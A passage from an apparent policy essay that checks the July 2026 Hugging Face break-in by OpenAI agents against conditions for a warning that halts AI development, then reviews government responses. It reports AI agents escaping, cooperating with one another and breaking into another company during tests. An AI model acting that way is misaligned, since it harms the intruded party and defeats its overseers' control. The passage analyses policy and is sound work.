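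Researchers who favor a halt have proposed conditions that a warning must meet to change policy. It must come early enough for people to respond, and it must be vivid, sudden and surprising. People must blame AI for it and turn against further development rather than toward more AI for defense. Somebody must also have a suitable policy ready. The thalidomide scandal met this last condition because Senator Estes Kefauver had already spent more than two years working on drug legislation when the scandal gave it momentum.

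The table applies these conditions to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

| Condition | Did the break-in meet it? |
|---|---|
| Early enough | Yes. It did limited damage. |
| Vivid | Hardly. Nobody was hurt, and no service the public depends on failed. |
| Sudden | Partly. The attack took days, but the details emerged over several weeks. |
| Surprising | Partly. Researchers had warned of such escapes, but the agents' cooperation surprised many of them. |
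| Blamed on AI | Yes. OpenAI said that its own agents were responsible. |
| Turned people against further development | Partly. Many AI researchers asked for a slowdown, while investors opposed one. |
| A policy was ready | Only for reporting. There was no worked-out plan for slowing development. |

Platformer reports that nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies signed a statement in July asking the US government to start planning for a coordinated slowdown. The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. People rarely ask for limits on their own work, so the statement is better evidence of real alarm than one from the industry's critics would be. Some investors dismissed it as an attempt by the leading companies to shut out competitors.

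Governments mostly responded by asking questions. Fifteen American states demanded that evidence about the break-in be preserved, and California's attorney general reportedly opened an investigation. Two senators sent OpenAI questions in September. That month the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an agreement on oversight and the disclosure of incidents. It is hard to know how much of this diplomacy was due to the break-in, since several developers had reported similar incidents by then and AI was advancing quickly in other ways.

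This was a real response, but by early December the break-in had not led to any public American order restricting OpenAI's models, or to a federal law requiring developers to report such incidents. An investigation is a sensible first response to a new kind of failure, and five months is a short time to pass a law. But the leading American developers overtake one another about every five months, so a response that is quick by legislative standards may still lag behind the technology.

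The strength of the evidence does not easily explain the contrast with June. The government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models over a demonstration that had harmed nobody, but it issued no comparable public order when OpenAI's agents broke into another company. OpenAI had stopped using the main model involved, which made an order less urgent. The available legal tools probably mattered too. Export controls exist to keep technology from foreigners, so officials could at least try to apply them to a product that foreigners were using. They had no ready-made tool for agents that misbehaved inside an American company's own tests.
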